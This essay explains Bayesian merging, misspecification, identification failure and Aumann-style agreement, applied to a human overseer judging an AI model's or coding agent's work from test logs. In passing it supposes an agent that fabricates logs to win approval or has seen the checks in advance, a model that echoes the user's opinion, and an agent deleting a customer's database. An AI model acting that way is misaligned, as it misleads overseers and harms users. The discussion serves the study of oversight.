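If absolute continuity is optional, it matters how often two priors would satisfy it by chance. Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, put the probability at zero, even if the priors need only agree about the next observation.

No uniform distribution over priors exists, so the result depends on a definition of a random prior. Every possible log is a path through a tree that forks at each check, and a prior is a probability of passing at each fork. A population of priors counts as suitably random if its members' probabilities along a path don't cluster at particular values as the log grows. It also counts if those probabilities keep varying from member to member and the ones far apart on the path are nearly independent. When two parties' priors are drawn independently from such a population, then with probability 1 each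 party is certain that their forecasts for the next check will not merge.

The paper illustrates this with two populations. In the first, each member is certain of some fixed rate, and the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so two members are almost never certain of the same rate. In the second, each member's probability at each fork is either 1/3 or 2/3, as if chosen by a coin flip, so two members differ by 1/3 at about half the forks, forever.

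Nobody in either population learns anything about the pass rate. A population that learns from frequencies, like the coin watchers in QuantEcon's simulation, fails both of the paper's conditions because its forecasts cluster around the observed pass rate. So the theorem doesn't show that actual overseers and models will disagree forever. It does support Miller and Sanchirico's narrower claim that Bayes' rule alone doesn't make people learn, and that convergence has to come from substantive restrictions on what they believe. A person's restrictions would have to come from experience and a network's from training, and the two need not match.

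### Outcomes without a limit

David Freedman found a related problem in the 1960s that involves a single party. Suppose each check reports how many requests the software handled before it failed. That number has no upper limit, so there are infinitely many possible outcomes. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes a prior that Freedman constructed for this kind of problem. The true distribution is geometric, which here would mean that every request has the same chance of causing a failure. Although the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with the wrong chance of failure as the data come in.

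Freedman then proved that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the prior fails to find the truth for most pairs of a prior and a truth. "Most" has the topological meaning that Belot later used against Bayesians. Diaconis and Freedman connect this to disagreement by showing that, under mild conditions, a prior finds the truth in every case if and only if any other party, whatever its prior, is certain that the two parties' forecasts will merge. They use a weak kind of merging that ignores questions about exact values, such as "exactly 0.8", so a failure here is worse than the one in the opening example.

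Bayesians have replied that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. Diaconis and Freedman answered with priors that practising statisticians had proposed. One problem is to estimate the centre of a set of measurements whose error distribution is unknown. For certain symmetric error distributions, the Bayesian estimate swings forever between two wrong values on either side of the centre, while an ordinary mean or median converges to it. They warn that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

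Doob's theorem on convergence to the truth allows exceptions as long as the prior gives them probability zero. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considered this fully satisfactory if nature picks the truth by a random mechanism whose probabilities are known. If the truth is fixed and the prior is a convenience, one needs to know which cases the theorem leaves out. A network's learning bias looks much more like a convenience, since it is a by-product of choices developers made for other reasons.

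### When the truth is on neither list

Unlike in the cases so far, neither party can be right under misspecification, and the resulting gap shows up in ordinary forecasts. Suppose the real pass rate is 0.5. The overseer allows only 0.2 or 0.6, the model allows only 0.4 or 0.9, and each starts with even odds between its two options. The table gives their forecasts for the next check when exactly half the checks so far have passed.

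| Checks so far | Overseer's forecast | Model's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.650 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.477 | 0.462 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.553 | 0.404 | 0.150 |
| 20 | 0.593 | 0.400 | 0.193 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

After four checks the overseer and the model almost agree, but further evidence drives them apart. By 100 checks the overseer is almost certain of 0.6 and the model of 0.4. Someone who stopped at the fourth check would have concluded that the evidence was erasing the effect of the priors.

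Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out the general pattern. With enough data, belief is confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the party's list and on the real process. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show for a wide class of problems that belief gathers on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For a real rate of 0.5 and a hypothesized rate $\theta$, the divergence is

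$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[4\theta(1-\theta)\big]$$

which is 0.020 for both 0.4 and 0.6, 0.223 for 0.2 and 0.511 for 0.9. Each party has therefore found the best hypothesis on its own list. More data will only make it more certain.

Berk also showed that belief may never settle. If the true pass rate is 0.5, a party that allows only 0.4 and 0.6 has two equally good options. Each pass multiplies its odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each fail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend on the running difference between passes and fails. After 10,000 checks, that difference is typically around 100 in either direction. The party will usually be nearly certain of one rate, and may become just as certain of the other later in the same log.

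The best hypothesis on the list does not always lead to the best decisions. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2004) constructed a problem in which a Bayesian method for sorting items into classes keeps making more errors than the best achievable classifier, however much data it receives.

### How far the replies reach

Defenders of the optimistic thesis can point out that many real questions have only a few possible outcomes. For a die with a fixed number of sides, *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) considers all Bayesians who put at least a certain amount of prior weight on every reasonable region of possible probabilities. Their posteriors all concentrate near the observed frequencies for every sequence of throws, without even probability-zero exceptions. If passes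 and fails alternated forever in a log, two such parties would still come to agree that the pass rate is one half, though both would miss the pattern.

This reply applies fairly well to a person and a network if someone has reduced the question to a few categories and a long run of similar checks. It is of little use for judging a whole codebase, where the possible outcomes far outnumber the observations. Diaconis and Freedman expected the trouble they found with infinitely many outcomes to appear in large finite samples too, when the problem has many dimensions.

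Another reply is that each party can keep some belief in possibilities it would otherwise rule out. Suppose the overseer and the model in the table had each reserved 1% of their belief and spread it evenly over all pass rates. After 250 passes in 500 checks, that reserve would hold about 97% of each party's belief, and their forecasts would be 0.503 and 0.497. The reserve works here because the true pass rate is fixed and the reserve covers all fixed rates. It would not have covered the expiring certificate in the previous section.

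Kalai and Lehrer proposed a more general version, in which a party's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning some positive weight on the actual process. Miller and Sanchirico object that a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of the uncountably many possible processes, so a party must already know a lot to include the right one. Solomonoff's predictor is broad enough to answer much of this objection, but no computer can run it exactly, and Li and Teng's result on rare sources shows how badly a close approximation can do. A human overseer who reserves 5% for "something I haven't thought of", by contrast, has attached no forecasts to it and so can't use Bayes' rule to raise or lower the 5%.

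Diaconis and Freedman suggest a test that doesn't require a list of hypotheses. One invents a sequence of data, computes the posterior and asks whether it would be acceptable to believe if the data really came out that way. If not, the prior needs revising. An overseer can try this on a network by giving it made-up logs and reading its forecasts, although a finite number of them will not expose every blind spot.

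John Earman suggested that scientific communities solve the problem socially, because shared decisions about what gets probability zero help to define them. Two engineers with the same training may well consider the same kinds of fault. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this claim needs evidence, and that it becomes true by definition if shared zeros are part of what makes a group a community. The evidence would be even harder to get for a person and a network. A language model learned from text that people wrote, which is some reason to expect overlap in what the two rule out. But while engineers can ask one another what they have ruled out, a network's answer to that question may not describe what its weights do.

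The most useful reply for oversight drops the requirement that the parties agree about the infinite future. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, find many cases where parties come to agree about near-future events at almost all times without absolute continuity. For instance, it is enough that one party's prior is diffused around the other's, as the model's even spread over pass rates is around the overseer's 0.8. Noguchi (2015) reports that research on learning in games has mostly focused on weak merging, which is sufficient for players to reach an equilibrium. Weak merging is usually sufficient for an overseer deciding about the next batch of work as well.

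Agreement about forecasts is also useful because people can check forecasts without knowing which hypotheses produced them. Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging*, prove that merging with the real probabilities is equivalent to being calibrated, meaning that long-run frequencies match the forecasts. They must match on patterns within the log as well as overall. If the results in a log alternate, a forecaster who always gives 0.5 matches the overall frequency but gives the wrong probability for every check. An overseer can therefore record a network's forecasts and their own, and compare both with the results. However, the equivalence concerns the long run, and a finite record covers only the kinds of event that have already come up. For example, the record may contain no outcome relevant to whether the agent will ever delete a customer's database until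 the agent deletes one.

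## The case that parties can read the same evidence differently forever

An overseer and a model can keep disagreeing even if neither has ruled anything out. If they consider the same logs and the same long-run pass rates possible, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, and they come to agree about future checks. They may still disagree about whether the work is sound, because neither is certain how passes and fails relate to soundness.

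The economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz made the main version of this argument in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016). They questioned the common prior, the assumption that people would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Economists often defend it by arguing that shared experience brings beliefs together. In the paper's counterexample, two economists read an estimate suggesting that people's behaviour depends on their peers' behaviour. The one who already thought such effects were small is more likely to suspect the data or the method, and so gives the estimate less weight.

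### A log that leaves the question open

*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, mentions a case that needs no calculus. Suppose both parties think the long-run pass rate will be either 0.7 or 0.3, and that sound work has a 90% chance of the higher rate and unsound work a 10% chance. If 70% of a very long log passes, both become certain that the rate is 0.7. That rate is nine times as likely for sound work as for unsound work, so each party multiplies its odds that the work is sound by 9. The overseer's probability that the work is sound rises from 1/3 to 0.818, and the model's rises from 2/3 to 0.947. Another million checks would measure the rate more exactly but leave the factor at 9, so these probabilities would not change.

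In the original spot-check example, each net pass multiplied the odds by 4, so the odds could grow without limit. Here either answer could have produced the long-run rate of 0.7, so identification fails, and the whole log provides no more evidence than that single rate. Value learning has the same problem if different preferences would lead to the same choices.

Identification can also be partial. *Common Identification and Common Learning* (2024) partitions the possible answers into groups, where the data eventually show which group contains the true answer but not which answer in that group is true. For example, tests that check only whether code runs separate code that runs from code that fails, but they don't show whether the code that runs does what the customer wanted.

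The parties can still forecast well. In the 0.7 case, both forecast a 70% chance of passing for the next check, and they are right. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) makes the related point that a single learner can come to predict perfectly without identifying the process behind the data. If the true pass rate is 0.5, a learner who considers only 0.4 and 0.6 possible can predict it exactly by giving each a weight of one half. So even if an overseer finds that a model's forecasts match the results, the model's opinion about the work could still be wrong.

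### The long-run posterior

Acemoglu and colleagues allow any pass rate between 0 and 1. Let $f_S(p)$ be the density a party gives to a long-run pass rate of $p$ if the work is sound, and $f_U(p)$ the density if it is unsound. A party that has seen $s$ passes in $n$ checks gives the log this probability if the work is sound:

$$P(\text{log} \mid S) = \int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s} f_S(p)\, dp$$

In a long log, $p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}$ is tiny except where $p$ is close to the observed rate $r = s/n$. The integral is then approximately $f_S(r)$ multiplied by $\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s} dp$. The probability of the log if the work is unsound has the same form, with $f_U(r)$ in place of $f_S(r)$, so the remaining integral cancels from the ratio:

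$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{log})}{P(U \mid \text{log})} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{P(S)}{P(U)} \times \frac{f_S(r)}{f_U(r)}$$

The prior odds always affect the final odds. If both densities are positive and finite at every rate, the last fraction is too, so neither party can become completely certain from any log. Two parties with the same densities multiply their odds by the same amount, so the model's odds remain four times the overseer's, as in the original example. But neither party's odds can now grow without limit, so the difference between their probabilities doesn't shrink to zero.

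### A thousandth of doubt

The paper's main example needs only a little doubt about the checks. Suppose the overseer expects sound work to pass about 80% of checks and unsound work to fail about 80%. The model expects 82% in both cases. Each party is nearly certain that the actual rate will fall within a window of width 0.01 around its own figure, but allows a 0.001 chance that passing a check means nothing, in which case any rate is equally likely. Their priors are still 1/3 and 2/3.

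A party's density is $0.001 + 0.999/0.01 = 99.901$ inside its window and 0.001 everywhere else. At a long-run rate of 0.80, the overseer's density is therefore 99.901 if the work is sound and 0.001 if it is unsound, so the overseer multiplies the odds that the work is sound by about 100,000. For the model, 0.80 lies outside the window whether the work is sound or not, so its density is 0.001 in both cases. It therefore treats the checks as uninformative and keeps its prior.

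| Long-run pass rate | Overseer | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.333 | 0.999995 | 0.667 |
| 0.80 | 0.99998 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.18 | 0.333 | 0.00002 | 0.333 |
| Outside every window | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The gap between the parties' beliefs is never less than the 1/3 they started with. Liang notes that this result is stronger than a failure to agree, because their final beliefs differ on every log.

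The overseer is about 99.9% sure that the rate will fall in one of the overseer's own windows, near 0.80 or 0.20, and so expects to learn whether the work is sound. The overseer also knows that the model will regard either rate as meaningless. The model likewise expects to learn whether the work is sound, but from a rate near 0.82 or 0.18, and predicts that the overseer will regard either of those as meaningless. Before the log begins, each calculates that the gap will grow from 1/3 to an average of about 5/9. The 2006 paper calls this "agreement to eventually disagree".

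This expectation can change what people do. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an asset that pays \$1 in one state of the world and nothing in the other. Its owner thinks the good state has a probability of 1/3, and a buyer who can set the price thinks 2/3. If the buyer pays a third of a dollar now, their expected profit is 1/3 of a dollar. But the buyer also thinks there is a 2/3 chance that they will soon know the asset is worth \$1 while the owner will still sell for the same price. The expected profit from waiting is therefore $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$ of a dollar, so they don't trade until the evidence arrives. If both were certain how to read the evidence, they would trade immediately. Similarly, an overseer and a model might both want more checks because each believes that only it will learn from them.

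### How much depends on the shape of the doubt

Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with a standard case, in which each party is certain of the pass rates for sound and unsound work, though the two may disagree about those rates. An overseer certain of 0.80 and 0.20 multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 4 for each pass, and a model certain of 0.82 and 0.18 multiplies them by about 4.6. If more than half of a long log passes, both become certain that the work is sound. Bohren and Hauser (2017), in *Bounded Rationality and Learning*, similarly find that people who learn from one another's actions as well as from their own information eventually learn the truth if their picture of how the information arises is approximately correct.

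Small errors in what the parties are certain of can therefore be harmless, but small doubts may still prevent agreement. The paper's first main result is that, whatever rates the parties expect, some vanishingly small doubt would leave each nearly certain that it will learn the truth and that their beliefs will end up substantially different. This doesn't mean that every small doubt has this effect.

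The example above uses an extreme form of doubt. The model treats 0.80 as no closer to its expected 0.82 than 0.30, whereas most reviewers who expected 0.82 and saw 0.80 would decide their estimate was slightly off. The second main result concerns this point and depends on the tails of a party's density, meaning how fast the density falls with distance from the expected rate.

With exponential tails, like those of the normal distribution, the parties still reach agreement as the doubt shrinks. If the model's density is normal around 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.01, then 0.80 is 2 standard deviations from what it expects of sound work and 62 from what it expects of unsound work. The density ratio is about $e^{1920}$, so the model is as convinced as the overseer. With polynomial tails, like those of the Pareto and t distributions, the ratio stays bounded however narrow the density becomes.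 If the density falls with the square of the distance, the ratio at 0.80 is $(0.62/0.02)^2 = 961$ at any width. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that such tails arise naturally from uncertainty about one's own uncertainty. For instance, a normal distribution with an unknown variance can become a t distribution.

A ratio of 961 would still raise the model's probability from 2/3 to 0.9995, so polynomial tails alone hardly matter when the expected rates are this close. They matter more if the overseer expects a rate of 0.65 and the model expects 0.95. Then, at a long-run rate of 0.65, the model's ratio is only $(0.60/0.30)^2 = 4$, which raises its probability to 0.889 and no further.

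A more realistic reviewer might combine the bell curve with the 0.001 chance that passes mean nothing. At a pass rate of 0.80, that reviewer's density ratio is about 5,400, enough for near-certainty. At 0.75, the bell curve contributes almost nothing, so the ratio is 1 and the reviewer keeps the prior belief. The two densities cross about 4.6 standard deviations from the expected rate. A large, lasting disagreement is therefore possible only if the parties' expectations differ by several times the error each allows for. That is quite possible if a person and a network are both overconfident about what a test suite measures.

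### Near-agreement that does not last

Acemoglu and colleagues' third main result is that beliefs can become very close, and stay close for a long time, before they diverge. The smaller the doubt, the longer they stay close. The table shows the parties with the windows again, for the case where exactly 80% of the checks pass throughout.

| Checks so far | Overseer | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
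| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.064 |
| 15,000 | 1.000 | 0.694 | 0.306 |
| 20,000 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

After 1,000 checks, chance can explain the difference between the 80% pass rate and the 82% the model expected. After 20,000 it can't, so the model treats the checks as unreliable and returns to its prior. If the work is sound, the model had the right answer for thousands of checks and then lost it, even though its estimate of the pass rate kept improving.

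The disagreement appears sooner when expectations differ more. If the model had expected 0.95, it would still have agreed with the overseer after 10 checks but been back at 0.67 after 100. In one plotted case, with a doubt of about a thousandth, the expected disagreement starts to grow rapidly after only about 30 observations.

Present agreement therefore gives only limited reassurance. At 1,000 checks, the overseer and the model give the same answer, and no one could tell from their stated probabilities that they read the checks differently. The overseer would learn more by asking what pass rates the model expects from sound and unsound work, and what rate would make it distrust the checks. Made-up logs of the kind Diaconis and Freedman suggested for testing a prior would also help, as long as some are much longer than the real one.

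Consensus is also weak evidence that a source is informative. In *Learning about informativeness* (2024), people act one after another, each seeing a private signal and what everyone before them did. An outside observer tries to tell from their actions whether the signals are informative. The observer is sure to find out eventually only if people with uninformative signals would keep disagreeing forever. If they might instead settle on the same action by imitation, the observer may see a consensus that either informative or uninformative signals could have produced.

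### Evidence that pushes two parties apart

Disagreement can also grow after a single observation. Nielsen and Stewart give an exact condition for when evidence polarizes two parties. If the overseer's probability $H(S)$ starts no higher than the model's $M(S)$, and neither is 0 or 1, evidence $e$ lowers the first and raises the second exactly when their likelihood ratios lie on opposite sides of 1:

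$$\frac{H(e \mid S)}{H(e \mid \neg S)} \;<\; 1 \;<\; \frac{M(e \mid S)}{M(e \mid \neg S)}$$

The condition applies to any finite log, since a party can treat the whole log as one piece of evidence. It doesn't require extreme priors or a mistake by either side, and unlike the Consensus-or-Polarization Law, it doesn't involve infinite data. So the polarization psychologists have observed in experiments doesn't by itself show that anyone was irrational.

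In one example, two parties give some claim $G$ probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. They agree that a coin is fair and that its result has nothing to do with $G$. Both therefore give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the coin "matches" $G$, meaning that it lands heads and $G$ is true or lands tails and $G$ is false. If the coin lands heads, it matches only if $G$ is true, so their probabilities for a match become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, they become 0.9 and 0.1. Either result moves them from agreement about the match to a gap of 0.8, and both parties knew this before the toss.

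Something similar could easily happen with a test log. Suppose the log records each check as 1 or 0 without explanation. The overseer is 90% sure that 1 means the check failed, as in many error codes, and the model is 90% sure that it means the check passed. Before looking, both think the next check is as likely to pass as to fail. The log then shows a 1. The overseer now thinks there is a 10% chance that the check passed, while the model thinks there is a 90% chance.

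In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) similarly attribute diverging opinions to people forming a one-dimensional opinion from two-dimensional information. In the log example, the two dimensions are the number and what it means, and the opinion is whether the check passed.

Two parties can grow further apart on one question without growing further apart overall. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts learn which candidates won two primaries. One expert's probability that a given party will win the general election falls from 0.417 to 0.333, while the other's rises from 0.583 to 0.667. The total variation distance between their beliefs is 1/3 both before and after. An overseer who follows a single headline question may therefore misjudge how far apart the parties are.

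The gap can also grow over an endless log. Acemoglu and colleagues show in the 2006 paper that if two parties' density ratios differ by at least some fixed amount at every possible rate, then for some pairs of similar priors the parties end up further apart than they started on every log. The parties with the windows nearly meet that condition. If both had started at 1/2, each would have been about 99.9% sure that they would end up 1/2 apart.

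### Calibration and what it needs

One objection is that everyone knows a passed check is evidence of sound work. The 2006 paper proves that both parties would then expect to learn the truth and to agree, provided they are certain that sound work passes more than half its checks and unsound work fails more than half. They can still be unsure of the exact rates.

The authors doubt that people are ever quite so certain. Radioactive residue at three sites in a country might look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but if inspectors found it at every site they tested, they would start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, if sound work normally passes 80% of checks, a log showing that all 10,000 checks passed might make an overseer wonder whether the agent had seen them in advance. The 2016 paper adds that agreement can fail even if more passes never count against soundness, but each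 party then expects lasting disagreement in only one of the two cases, either when the work is sound or when it is unsound.

Refusing to doubt the checks also causes problems. A party that is certain of the wrong pass rates never corrects its forecasts, as in the previous section, and such certainty can also lead to worse disagreements. Suppose both parties are certain that sound work passes at least 75% of checks. The overseer thinks unsound work passes at most 25%, and the model thinks it passes at most 0.1%. If 20% of the checks pass, the overseer becomes certain that the work is unsound. For the model, 20% is too high for unsound work and too low for sound work, but 75% fits the result better than 0.1% does, so the model becomes certain that the work is sound.

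The most practical answer is to calibrate the checks on cases with known answers. In the example with rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the overseer and the model could run the checks on many programs known to be sound and many known to be unsound. If the sound programs pass 70% of the time and the unsound ones 30%, the parties' estimates of the two rates will no longer overlap, and a long log on new work will settle the question for both of them. Calibration would also show what the ones and zeros mean, which takes only a single check with a known result. Running more checks on the disputed work would neither separate the rates nor show what the results mean. Acemoglu and colleagues write that gathering more information doesn't cure the problem "unless it somehow restores full identification".

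Calibration needs known answers that both parties accept and that don't depend on the judgement in dispute. For some kinds of code, these could be project maintainers' verdicts, such as those METR collected. The known cases must also resemble the new ones. Even if a 0.001 probability remains that they don't, calibration still helps, because both parties now expect 0.80. They will agree if the new work passes at about 0.80 or 0.20. If it passes at 0.70, they will both stop trusting the checks and go back to 1/3 and 2/3.

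When people have no independent answer to check a source against, they tend to rely on their own judgement. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, study people who never see the truth and who judge each source by how well it matches their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased. Small biases can then produce large differences in whom they trust. Suppose an overseer's unaided impressions of code have a correlation of only 0.1 with its real quality. A perfect reviewer's reports would then also have a correlation of 0.1 with those impressions. A useless reviewer that shares the overseer's taste in coding style might reach 0.05 and so look half as good as the perfect one. In the paper, people can come to trust biased sources on their own side more than accurate neutral ones, and seeing a wider range of sources doesn't always help.

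Errors of this kind also spread from old sources to new ones. In *Learning News Bias* (2023), a person who slightly misjudges the slant of familiar news outlets uses them to assess unfamiliar ones, and so misjudges those in the same direction. An overseer who validates a new test suite against a trusted one runs the same risk. The two parties might also adopt each other's way of reading the checks. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) models people who exchange interpretations as well as opinions but never compare those interpretations with data. Agreement reached that way would not be evidence that the shared reading was correct.

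The parties sometimes doubt the motives of whoever produced the evidence. The 2006 paper includes a news outlet that may be honest or may want its readers to believe a particular thing. A biased outlet copies the reports an honest one would make if that thing were true, so readers can never be sure it is true, however many reports they see. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the coding agent writes whatever log will win approval, and that otherwise the log is honest and long enough to be decisive. A good log then raises the overseer's probability from 1/3 to 0.833 and the model's from 2/3 to 0.952, and a longer log would raise neither any further. If investigating the agent reduced that 10% to 1%, the same log would raise the two probabilities to 0.980 and 0.995.

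## The case for exchanging opinions as well as data

In the example with the narrow windows, the overseer and the model could each predict how the other would read the log, but neither treated that as a reason to change its own reading. On another view, this is a mistake. The model's expectation that sound work passes 82% of checks may come from code reviews in its training data, and the overseer's figure of 80% may come from years of work with the agent. Neither can share that experience as a log, but each can state an opinion, which is evidence about the experience behind it.

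### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved the central result in 1976. If an overseer and a model have a common prior, and their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

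The proof divides the possible states of the world into cells, separately for each party. A cell is a set of states that the party can't tell apart given its evidence. Let $C$ be the smallest set of states that the parties commonly know to contain the true one. $C$ is made up of whole overseer cells, and because $p$ is common knowledge, the overseer's probability for the claim is $p$ in each of them. Averaging over those cells gives $P(\text{claim} \mid C) = p$. But $C$ is also made up of whole model cells, with probability $q$ in each, so $P(\text{claim} \mid C) = q$ and therefore $p = q$.

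Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than knowing each other's probabilities. Bonanno (2015), in a game theory textbook, gives a case in which one person's probability is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. This is consistent with the theorem because the first person doesn't know that the second knows the first's probability.

### Reaching agreement by stating numbers

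John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how parties can get from different opinions to common knowledge. The parties announce their probabilities, update on what they hear and announce again. If the number of possible states is finite, they agree after finitely many rounds.

Bonanno gives an example with two scientists, who can be replaced by the overseer and the model. Suppose the code is in one of seven states, and both parties start by assigning the same probabilities to them. The model runs a test with three possible results, and the overseer inspects the code, which has two possible results.

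| State | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight (out of 32) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Work sound? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model's test result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Overseer's inspection | X | X | Y | X | Y | Y | Y |

Before looking, the overseer and the model both give soundness a probability of 24/32, or 0.75. The true state is f. The model's test shows 2, which leaves d, e and f, so the model raises its probability to 12/14, or 0.857. The overseer's inspection shows Y, which leaves c, e, f and g, so the overseer lowers theirs to 15/21, or 0.714. They tell each other only these two updated probabilities.

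In state d the overseer would have said 0.818, so the model rules out d and moves to 7/9, or 0.778. In state g the model would have said 0, so the overseer rules out g and moves up to 15/17, or 0.882. Both then announce their new probabilities. In state c the model would now be certain that the work was sound, so when it announces 0.778, the overseer rules out c. Only e and f remain for the overseer, whose probability is now also 0.778.

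Exchanging opinions led the overseer and the model to the same conclusion as pooling the test and the inspection would have. It also moved them further from the truth, because the work is unsound in state f and both became more confident that it was sound. Parties can also agree without pooling what they know. Suppose the code is sound if it targets the version of the database that the customer runs, and unsound otherwise. The model knows which of two versions the code targets, the overseer knows which one the customer runs, and each considers both versions equally likely for the fact it doesn't know. Both put the probability that the code is sound at 1/2, so they agree at once, although either could have settled the question by telling the other which version it knew about. Exchanging opinions is therefore a poor substitute for sharing data when a party could simply show it.

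### How many messages it takes

Finitely many rounds could still be far too many. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that honest, rational people disagree because they don't have time to talk long enough, and proved the opposite. For two parties with a common prior to come within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to exchange a number of messages of order

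$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

The bound is the same however much each party knows. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, it is of order 8,000.

Exchanging opinions helps because a Bayesian who hears an opinion should, on average, move all the way to it. In Aaronson's illustration, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks 90%. Averaged over all the situations in which Alice would say 90%, Bob's next estimate has to be 90%, not the 10% or 15% he might move to out of politeness. The same holds in the seven-state example, where the model's estimate is 0.857 in states a to f. The overseer's next estimate is 0.818 in three of those states, with total weight 11, and 0.882 in the other three, with total weight 17, so its weighted average is also 0.857.

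Write $p_t$ for the probability in message $t$. Because each new estimate averages out to the one before it,

$$E[p_{t+1}^2] = E[p_t^2] + E[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2]$$

Whenever the parties are more than $\varepsilon$ apart with probability above $\delta$, the last term is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The mean square can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ times. The mean square also starts no lower than the square of the prior probability and ends no higher than the prior probability. Those two values differ by at most 1/4, so 2,000 messages are always enough at these tolerances.

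Aaronson also shows that the bound keeps the same order if the parties send two-bit summaries instead of exact numbers. Computation is a bigger obstacle than communication, because perfect Bayesian reasoning is hard to carry out. Aaronson gives a procedure that lets parties with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians so well that a referee couldn't tell the difference, but its running time is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is about half a trillion when both tolerances are 0.05.

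### What made the priors differ?

With different priors, Aumann's proof fails at the last step. The overseer's average over $C$ is $H(\text{claim} \mid C)$ and the model's is $M(\text{claim} \mid C)$, and these need not be equal. In the spot-check example, before any checks, the overseer's probability is 1/3 and the model's is 2/3. If each already knows the other's prior, neither learns anything from hearing the other's probability, and they can repeat the same numbers forever.

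An opinion can still convey evidence between parties with different priors. Suppose the model has seen one check that the overseer hasn't, and now gives a claim a probability of 8/9. An overseer who knows that the model started from 2/3 can work out that its odds rose by a factor of 4, apply the same factor and move from 1/3 to 2/3. The overseer has then taken the new evidence into account, but the two still disagree because their priors differ. An overseer who doesn't know the model's prior can't tell whether the 8/9 reflects strong evidence or a high prior. And if both had already seen the check, an overseer who also updated on the model's opinion would count it twice.

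Now suppose instead that both parties started with a prior of 1/2, and that separate experience doubled the model's odds, taking it to 2/3, and halved the overseer's, taking it to 1/3. If the two bodies of experience are independent given whether the work is sound, they cancel out, and both parties should move to 1/2. Whether the parties should keep their estimates or agree completely therefore depends on where the 1/3 and the 2/3 came from.

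Aaronson, following Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, objects to explaining disagreement by different priors. Something must have made the priors differ, such as different friends or teachers. Before that influence, the two people had the same prior, so their current priors are really posteriors from different life experiences. If we trace the difference back far enough, it would have to be in their genes. Someone who knows that other genes would have given them the opposite opinion has little reason to trust their own.

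Subjective Bayesians can reply that no one has to justify a coherent prior, and the results of Acemoglu and colleagues undermine the usual economic defence of the common prior. Bonanno also points out a difficulty with going back in time. It is straightforward to ask what people would believe with more information, because they can update on it. But asking what they would believe with less means removing information, and Bayes' rule has no operation for that.

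A common prior also restricts what people can believe now. In another of Bonanno's examples, one person can't distinguish states a and b and thinks them equally likely, a second thinks the same of b and c, and a third can't distinguish a and c but thinks a is three times as likely as c. No single prior could have produced all three opinions.

The regress is even weaker for a person and a network, because they never shared an earlier state of mind to go back to. But it is still useful to ask what caused an opinion. If an overseer learns that a model is optimistic because its training rewarded code for running, they have a reason to discount that optimism. They have a reason to move towards it if it comes from thousands of reviewed patches. If the model is echoing the user's opinion, its agreement provides no evidence.

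### Agreement without a common prior

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) drops the assumption of a common prior and asks how long people and AI agents would need to reach agreement. The latest version of the paper is *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). The analysis covers $N$ agents and $M$ tasks. Each task has at most $D$ possible states and a function that gives every state a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 for sound and 0 for unsound. The agents exchange messages until, with overall probability at least $1-\delta$, each pair's expected values are within $\varepsilon$ of each other on every task.

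Nayebi measures how far apart two priors are by the smallest total change that would make them the same:

$$\nu = \min_{p}\big(\lVert H-p\rVert_1 + \lVert M-p\rVert_1\big)$$

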